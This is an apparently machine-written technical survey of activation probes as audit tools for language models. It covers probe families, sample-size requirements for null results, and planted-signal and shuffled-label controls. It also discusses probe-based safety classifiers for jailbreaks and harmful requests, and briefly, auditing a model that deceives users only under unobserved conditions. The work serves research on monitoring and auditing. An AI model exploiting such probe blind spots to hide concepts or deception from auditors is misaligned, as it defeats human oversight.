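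Malik and ElSherief (2026) argue in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation* that ordinary behavioural concepts need several directions, because methods based on one direction miss finer traits that appear only after the main one is removed. They use iterative nullspace projection to find a subspace for each persona of a language model, such as answering with emoji or in a frustrated tone. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, scaling the whole subspace up or down changed the emoji persona by +71% and −54%, compared with +30% and −17% for adding or subtracting a single vector. But the single vector was better at suppressing refusals. Malik and ElSherief also attribute much of their advantage to scaling what is already present instead of adding a fixed amount, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using several directions.

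### Product probes and affine invariance

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* arrives at low-rank quadratic probes by requiring the probe family to be affine invariant. If the family contains a function $f(r)$, it must also contain $f(Ar + b)$ for every invertible matrix $A$ and vector $b$.

The theorem that only the polynomials up to some degree qualify also requires the family to consist of all the weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. The one-dimensional case shows why this leaves only polynomials. If a family contains $r^2$, it must also contain $(r - t)^2 = r^2 - 2tr + t^2$ for every $t$, and all of these are weighted sums of $r^2$, $r$ and 1. If it contains $\mathrm{ReLU}(r)$, it must also contain $\mathrm{ReLU}(r - t)$ for every $t$. Each of these bends at a different point, so no finite list can produce them all.

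The theorem is a weaker objection to MLP probes than it may seem. MLP probes of fixed width satisfy the first requirement, since $W_1(Ar + b)$ only changes the first layer's weights and offsets. They fail the second because the sum of two such MLPs can require a wider MLP. The paper tested stability by applying 20 random changes of coordinates to activations from a small Pythia model and retraining each probe. The average AUC was 0.985 for a rank-1 product probe and 0.848 for an MLP with a similar number of parameters, whose results also varied far more. Since the MLP family contains the same functions in every coordinate system, this instability must come from training, not from what the family can represent.

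A full quadratic probe soon becomes impractical. For Pythia-70M, with 512-dimensional activations, it took 44 minutes to train, and at 768 dimensions it was infeasible within the researchers' resources. The paper therefore recommends rank-$R$ product probes:

$$f(r) = \sum_{k=1}^{R} \alpha_k\,(u_k^\top r + a_k)(v_k^\top r + c_k) + w^\top r + c_0$$

Any affine change of coordinates also leaves this family unchanged. That isn't true of probes that use only a few chosen products of coordinates, because the change turns each product into a mixture of many.

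The main test was whether a probe could tell if a subject and a verb agree in number. The researchers paired subjects with verbs from different sentences, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the sentence. If singular is +1 and plural is −1, agreement is the product of the two values, which is +1 when they match and −1 when they don't. The researchers first trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties such as number, tense and part of speech. They applied these probes to both words and gave the resulting 60 scores to a second probe, or "head". The last column of the table is instead for a bilinear probe on the raw activations. All entries are AUCs.

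| Model | Linear head | Full quadratic head | Rank-1 product head | Bilinear probe, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 0.703 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 0.694 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 0.723 |

A product of linear-probe scores is still a quadratic function of the original activations, so the product head's lead of 16.8 to 20.0 points over the linear head shows that a quadratic probe can read agreement from the activations. But the rank-1 product was not enough by itself, because much of the success came from the labelled grammatical properties that the first stage had learned. The bilinear probe that started from raw activations did worse than the linear head, so an auditor who knew nothing about grammar and tried only that probe would have greatly underestimated the agreement information in the activations. The full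 quadratic head contains the rank-1 head as a special case but still scored lower, because it fitted its training data almost perfectly and generalised poorly.

Similar interactions occur in safety monitoring. The paper defines a policy mismatch as either complying with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. Identifying a mismatch requires knowing both whether the prompt is risky and whether the response is a refusal. A linear head on the scores for these two facts reached an AUC of 0.906, while a rank-1 product head reached 0.976.

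### Where invariance and matching disagree

Two reasons to choose a probe family are affine invariance, which keeps its results from depending on arbitrary coordinates, and matching, which ensures that it covers what the later layers could compute. The same family sometimes satisfies both. A rank-1 product is the kind of score that an attention head computes for a pair of tokens, and a gated MLP block can compute one with two hidden units, apart from the normalisation.

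A family of polynomial probes can be perfectly invariant and still miss a concept that a later block could compute, if the concept needs a higher degree than the auditor allowed. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* places $2N$ points evenly around a circle and gives them alternating labels. Polynomials of degree $N - 1$ do no better than chance, while polynomials of degree $N$ classify at least 98.5% of new points correctly, for every $N$ from 2 to 8. With 16 points, the degree-7 family therefore fails despite being invariant. A block with 15 ReLU units could separate the same points without error by projecting them onto a direction where no two coincide and switching its answer wherever the label changes.

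The paper tested probes on activations from Pythia models processing sentences that stated whether each of three claims was true. Heads that took the scores of linear probes for the individual claims as input had to predict whether an odd number of the claims were true. Degree-2 heads reached an AUC of at most 0.68, while degree-3 heads reached at least 0.999 at every layer tested. An auditor who doesn't know how a concept is encoded can't know in advance what degree is needed.

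The two criteria also disagree about a faithful copy of a transformer block, because such a copy is not affine-invariant. The block divides its input by the root mean square of all the coordinates. If one coordinate becomes ten times larger, it dominates the root mean square and changes the normalized values of all the others, and in general no choice of the block's weights can undo this. This sensitivity to scale is a defect by the invariance criterion, but the probe should have it by the matching criterion, because the trained model uses these coordinates and not some equivalent set.

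Matching the probe's expressiveness to that of the later layers is the more relevant standard for claiming that information is absent from a particular model. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* itself says that the layers before the final readout may have other symmetries, which could allow richer families of probes.

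## How much data and which controls a null result needs

Suppose an auditor trains a probe on a few thousand labelled texts, and it scores at chance. The probe comes from a family that covers everything a chosen part of the model could compute. Another probe in the family might still read the concept easily, and training may have failed to find it. A more expressive family therefore makes a null result more relevant to the model but harder to trust, because such failures are more likely in large families.

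### What a test score contains

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Pimentel and colleagues split a probe's test loss into four parts. Let $H_\theta(Y \mid R)$ be the average loss that the trained probe would have on unlimited new data, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}$ its average loss on the actual test set. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}} = H(Y \mid R) + \underbrace{H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) - H(Y \mid R)}_{\text{expressivity gap}} + \underbrace{H_\theta(Y \mid R) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)}_{\text{training gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}} - H_\theta(Y \mid R)}_{\text{measurement error}}$$

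The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid R)$ doesn't depend on the probe. The auditor deliberately creates the expressivity gap to represent the model's own limits. The training gap is the extra loss when training doesn't find the best probe in the family. Neither gap can be negative, but measurement error can have either sign, and it shrinks as the test set grows.

Subtracting the test loss from $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ gives the auditor's estimate of the V-information:

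$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}} = I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) - \text{training gap} - \text{measurement error}$$

An estimate of zero is therefore compatible with any amount of V-information, as long as the training gap is equally large. For example, if the best probe in the family could extract 0.4 bits but the trained probe extracts 0.4 bits less, the auditor's estimate is zero.

Pimentel and colleagues warned that the analysis may be vacuous for a very expressive family of probes, such as one resembling the whole of BERT. The expressivity gap would then be small compared with the training gap, so the score would mostly reflect how well training went. Their own probe was much smaller, with about 98,000 weights in two 64-by-768 matrices. By their estimates, each English sentence supplied a syntax tree containing at least 31 bits of information, compared with at most one bit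 for a yes/no label.

For large families, they suggested a measure that accounts for the size of the training set. This would weaken the claim from "these layers couldn't extract the concept" to "these layers couldn't learn to extract the concept from this many examples". That may be enough for an auditor who worries about a developer with a small fine-tuning dataset.

### More weights than labels

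The table assumes a stylised transformer with activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each MLP block has four times as many hidden units, and each attention layer has four 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. The table leaves out offsets and other small terms. For a sense of how many labels are available, *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) trained probes on 1,000 documents for one task and 5,000 examples for another. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) had about 70,000 prompts.

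| Probe | Weights | Weights per label, 1,000 labels | Weights per label, 70,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4,096 | 4 | 0.06 |
| Quadratic, rank 8 | 66 thousand | 66 | 0.9 |
| Scores of one attention head of size 128 | 1.0 million | 1,000 | 15 |
| One MLP block | 134 million | 134,000 | 1,900 |
| Sixteen whole layers | 3.2 billion | 3.2 million | 46,000 |

These ratios show how little the labels constrain a large probe. With 1,000 texts, even the linear probe in the table can almost always fit any set of yes/no labels perfectly, including random ones. A perfect training score is therefore not evidence that the probe has learned the concept, and performance on new texts depends on which of the many perfect fits training happens to reach. The ratios don't determine how many labels a probe needs, though, because a linear probe can often learn a prominent concept from far fewer examples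 than it has weights.

### Starting from the model's own weights

An auditor can start the copy's 3.2 billion weights at the model's own values and adjust them slightly in training, instead of learning them from scratch. Those weights already turn activations into predictions about text, so training them on a related concept may require few labels.

Cunningham and colleagues retrained a copy of the last layers of a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They appended a question about whether the text was harmful and trained the layers to complete the answer. Retraining a single layer worked about as well as a separate classifier that uses a quarter of the full model's compute. The better linear probes performed between classifiers that use 2% and 9% of the full model's compute. One of these probes also had a question appended, so the question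 alone doesn't explain the retrained layer's advantage.

Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear improvement over retraining one. A larger copy can compute everything a smaller one can, because the additional layers can keep their old weights. One layer may have been enough for this task, or the larger copies could have done better but training failed to reach better weights. In early experiments, the best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, depended strongly on the number of retrained layers. The researchers adjusted for this, but an auditor who used one learning rate for every copy could get a null result because the rate was badly chosen.

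Fine-tuning can also do worse than a linear probe. In one quick trial, LoRA did, which freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank additions to them. The cause may have been overfitting or too short a search for good settings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that probes were about as robust as small fine-tuned external classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, and that the two seemed to pick up complementary signals. If so, an auditor who tries only one may miss something the other would find.

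A lightly fine-tuned copy also supports a different claim from one trained from scratch. Its weights stay close to the model's own, so its failure is evidence that a short round of fine-tuning could not unlock the concept, which is often the auditor's concern. The failure is much weaker evidence that the concept is unusable, because that would have to be true for every setting of the weights.

Some recent models come with an extra transformer layer that drafts future tokens to speed up generation. Zhang and colleagues built a probe from this layer, keeping it frozen and training only an input vector and a linear readout, for a total of 8,200 weights. After training on 1,000 long documents, the probe correctly identified which of 100 new ones contained personal information. An MLP probe with 8.4 million weights was only 72% accurate.

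The frozen layer's advantage over the MLP is more likely due to its access to individual tokens than to its pretraining. The MLP received only an average over all the tokens, in which a short passage of personal information nearly disappears. A third probe, with 412,000 weights trained from scratch, scored each token separately and also reached 100%.

### The smallest signal an audit could detect

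Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, worked out how much test data an audit for social bias needs. In their model, a fraction $\alpha$ of the texts contains a demographic marker, such as "man" or "woman". The activations of these texts form two bell-shaped clusters whose centres are $s$ standard deviations apart. The remaining texts are neutral, lie halfway between the clusters, and have labels unrelated to their content. The highest AUC that any probe can reach is then

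$$(1-\alpha)^2\,p_0 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,p_1 + \alpha^2\,p_2, \qquad p_k = \Phi\!\left(\frac{k\,s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Here $p_k$ is the chance that the best probe correctly ranks two texts, one from each class, if $k$ of them have markers. Without any markers the ranking is a coin toss, since $\Phi(0)$ is one half.

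To count as a detection, the AUC has to stand out from chance variation. On $n$ test texts, half from each class, an uninformative probe's AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3n}$. Suppose the auditor wants a false alarm rate of $\delta$ and a probability $1-\gamma$ of detecting a real signal, which statisticians call the power. If $z_q$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $q$, the smallest detectable fraction of marked texts is roughly

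$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

With 1,000 test texts, a separation of 2, a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.64 and 0.84, and the formula gives a threshold of 8.1%. Without the approximation, the threshold is 8.9%, where the best possible AUC is only 0.545. If 5% of the texts had markers, even an ideal probe would probably miss the signal. Detecting markers in 1% of texts would take about 76,000 test texts.

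These numbers account for measurement error but not the training gap, because they assume the auditor already has the best probe. In simulations with a known separation, trained probes needed about 2 to 2.5 times as many marked texts as the theory required. If that factor applied here, the real threshold would be around 18–22%.

Cross-validation, in which each text takes a turn in the test set, raises the threshold further. Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise and found that the AUC varied up to 1.31 times as much as the formula implies. They recommend multiplying the standard deviation by 1.4, which would raise the ideal probe's threshold from 8.9% to about 12.5%.

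They therefore say that an auditor who gets a null below the threshold should report the audit as "underpowered", not the model as "unbiased". In their example, an audit on 100 sentences returns an AUC of 0.55. Chance alone would produce deviations of about 0.06, so the result is no reason to think the model is clean. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) has a similar rule for experiments that intervene on activations, where a negative result supports only the conclusion "not established".

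It is also hard to know $\alpha$ outside a constructed dataset. Hai and Li trained a gender probe on explicitly marked sentences and applied it to "neutral" ones about people's jobs. It distinguished stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. Counting explicit markers would therefore understate the signal in ordinary text, where gender and occupation often go together.

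### Why nonlinear probes did not help with bias

Hai and Li compared linear probes with Gaussian kernel and MLP probes in 72 settings, covering six language models, four kinds of bias and three values of $\alpha$, with 300 texts each. The kernel probe's AUC was typically 0.068 below the linear probe's, and the MLP's was 0.015 below. The linear probe detected a signal in 69 settings, the MLP in 53 and the kernel probe in 46. Hai and Li advise auditors not to use nonlinear probes to rescue a weak audit.

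This is good advice for demographic markers, which linear probes could read almost perfectly when every text had one, but it doesn't apply to concepts whose encoding is unknown. Hai and Li assume that the clusters have the same shape and different centres, which makes a linear probe optimal in their model. The BlueDot country feature violates that assumption, and the linear probe would have failed however many texts were added.

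In this experiment, the MLP's extra flexibility was a disadvantage at this sample size. It missed 16 signals that the linear probe found on the same texts. An auditor with 300 texts who relied on the MLP alone, believing it to be the more powerful probe, would have reported more false absences than one who used the linear probe.

### Planting a signal the probe must find

The auditor can estimate the training gap by hiding a known signal in the activations and checking whether the probe finds it. The signal should have the form that the auditor is worried about missing. To imitate the country feature, one can give each text a random yes/no label and shift its activations along a direction $u$:

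$$r' = r + a\,m\,u$$

Here $a$ sets the strength. The multiplier $m$ is −1 or 1 with equal odds if the label is "yes", and −3 or 3 with equal odds if it is "no". The averages for the two labels stay equal, so linear probes must fail, but a probe that can square its input should succeed if $a$ is large enough. The auditor lowers $a$ until the probe stops finding the label, using the same number of texts and the same training settings as in the real audit.

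Such a signal may be easier to find than a real one, especially if the activations otherwise vary little along $u$. A control that leaves the activations unchanged avoids this problem. The auditor picks two concepts that linear probes can detect and labels each text by whether exactly one of them is present. If linear probes fail on the new label and the MLP learns it, MLP training works for at least one nonlinear concept at its natural strength. The MLP might still miss a concept that combines more features.

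Planted signals have shown that some tests are insensitive. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) found no evidence that certain descriptors of a network carry information that conventional measurements miss. The test became reliable only when the planted signal was about 7.7 times as strong as the level observed in the real descriptors, so the paper makes no claim about weaker signals. The planted signal was also linear, so the control gives little evidence about whether the test would detect nonlinear ones.

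Sensitivity can vary greatly between layers. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether its method could detect the removal of a direction that should matter for predicting a concept. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the detection rate was 79% at layer 4 and 100% at layer 8. In the 410-million-parameter model, it was 55% at layer 16 and 7% at layer 8. At layer 8 of the larger model, the removal had the opposite of its intended effect in 93% of cases, so the control had failed and the low detection rate can't be attributed to the method. An auditor should check that a planted signal is present before concluding anything from a failure to find it.

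Passing a planted-signal control isn't enough to support a null result if the planted signal is much stronger than any plausible real one. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a paper on emotion and audio, describes a null result on physiological data that passed all its controls. A later power calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect. The paper concludes that such a result can be uninformative even when its controls pass.

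### Shuffled labels

In a shuffled-label control, the auditor keeps the activations and randomly reassigns the real labels among the texts. Training many probes on such labels shows how far scores can vary from chance when the labels are unrelated to the activations. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks instead test how well a probe can memorise, by giving each word a consistent random tag.

The shuffling has to keep related labels together. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies models that track a changing state through a sequence, swaps whole series of labels between sequences instead of shuffling single labels. Its control probes stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of the baseline on each of three tasks. If an audit contains ten versions of each prompt, the auditor should move the labels of all ten together. Otherwise the control will make chance scores look less variable than they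 are.

For a null result, the shuffled-label control mainly reveals errors in the procedure. If a probe scores well below its shuffled-label scores on the real labels, that suggests a leak between training and test data, as in the POOLBENCH results. But the control can't show that a probe is sensitive. A broken probe that gives every text the same score has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on both the real and the shuffled labels, so it passes.

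*Excess Separability* (2026) gives a less extreme example. It uses probes to test whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training, and compares the result with a baseline that depends on which surface feature of the text the analyst chooses. Replacing a good feature with a poor one cut the test's power from 82.5% to 45%, while the false alarm rate stayed at or below 5%. An auditor who checked only for false alarms would have missed the loss of power. The paper therefore says that a null result needs to be reported with a detection floor.

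### Learning curves and ladders of probe size

A learning curve plots the test score against the number of training texts. If the score is still rising when the data run out, the training gap is not yet closed and the auditor should collect more. A flat curve at chance is more reassuring, but some probes start to improve only once they have enough data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. Probes that gave some tokens more weight than others needed a minimum amount of data to reach the best scores. On small datasets, a simple average over tokens did better. A planted signal also helps, because its learning curve shows roughly how many texts a probe would need before its score began to rise.

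A ladder repeats the audit with larger and larger probes. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* applies one to image networks, using decoders trained to reconstruct a layer's input from its output. Each decoder is a linear map plus an MLP whose width is 1, 4 or 16 times the number of output channels. The linear map starts at the best linear solution and the MLP's output starts at zero, so every decoder begins training as good as the linear one. The same precaution is useful for probes, because it makes a large probe less likely to do worse than a small one just because it was trained badly.

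The researchers set two criteria in advance. The first was that at least 80% of the layers should gain less than 0.01 in $R^2$ from the last increase in width, but only 63% did. The second was that decoders fitted to shuffled targets should have an $R^2$ below 0.1 on new data in at least 90% of layers, but they did so in only 58%. Shuffled targets give a decoder nothing real to learn, yet these decoders averaged 0.107 and 0.124 at the two larger widths, which suggests that zero was not the right baseline for "nothing recovered". Because neither criterion was met, the researchers treat their results for layers that compress their input as lower bounds.

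A ladder of probes can also stop too early, or its most expressive probe can be poorly trained. *Refit the Probe* reports that a nonlinear probe recovered nothing extra where a linear one did poorly, and concludes that the restriction to linear probes did not cause the poor scores. In one such case, the linear probe scored 0.560 and the nonlinear one 0.525. But a nonlinear probe with enough hidden units can copy a linear probe, exactly with ReLU because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$, and approximately with other activation functions. Unless the difference is noise, training failed to find the linear solution, and it could have missed better nonlinear ones too.

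### An upper limit in bits

"No better than chance" leaves open how much the activations might still reveal. A confidence limit is more informative. For each test text $i$, let $g_i$ be the number of bits by which the probe's loss is lower than that of a constant prediction. If the average is $\bar g$ and the standard deviation is $s_g$, an approximate 95% upper limit on the probe's true gain is

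$$\bar g + 1.645\,\frac{s_g}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 10,000 independent test texts, an average gain of 0.002 bits and a standard deviation of 0.2 bits, the limit is about 0.005 bits. If many texts come from the same template, they provide less information than independent texts, so the true limit is higher.

This limit applies only to the trained probe. A probe that always gives the constant prediction has $g_i = 0$ for every text, so its upper limit is exactly zero bits, whatever the activations contain. To extend the limit to the whole family, the auditor has to add an allowance for the training gap, and no formula gives that allowance for an unknown concept.

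Planted signals offer a partial substitute, because the auditor can calculate how many bits they carry. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) planted signals in synthetic data and found that, with 10,000 samples, one of its tests reached 80% power at about 0.003 to 0.005 nats (0.004 to 0.007 bits). Its full decision rule imposes further conditions, so this result doesn't establish the power of the whole audit. An auditor with similar results could say that the test would probably have detected a signal of the planted kind if it carried more than about 0.007 bits, but a signal of another kind might carry much more and go undetected.

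A small number of bits can also hide a serious exception, because the limit is an average over texts. Suppose a yes/no concept has even odds, and the activations reveal it completely in 5% of texts and not at all in the rest. The average is only 0.05 bits, but the model could act on the concept in one text out of twenty. In the worked example from the power analysis, almost 9% of texts had markers, but the average was only about 0.006 bits.

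### When the inputs change

V-information depends on the distribution of texts as well as on the probe family. In the simplified country feature, linear probes fail because the four groups of texts are equally common. If only 5% of texts mention food, while half still mention a country, the null result disappears even though the network is the same. Nearly all texts then lie at −3 (neither) or −1 (country only), so a single cut at −2 classifies 97.5% of all texts correctly.

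An auditor should therefore test on texts like those the model will process in use. Testing a probe that was trained on a different kind of text isn't enough, because it may fail where a retrained probe would succeed. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on more realistic ones. Adding as few as 32 examples from the new setting to the training data improved the scores significantly, so the activations contained more usable information than the original probes could extract.

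Relying on scores from familiar data can also lead an auditor to choose the wrong probe. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on data like their training set, and the partly retrained models had much higher losses than fully trained ones that did equally well on unfamiliar attacks. An auditor who chose a classifier by its loss in bits on the familiar data could have rejected one that generalised better.

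Labelled examples from the setting of interest would help, but for some concepts there are none. If a model deceives its users only under conditions nobody has observed, an auditor has to train the probe on staged or synthetic cases. Planted signals and learning curves can show that the probe works on those cases, but not that the model would encode real deception the same way.
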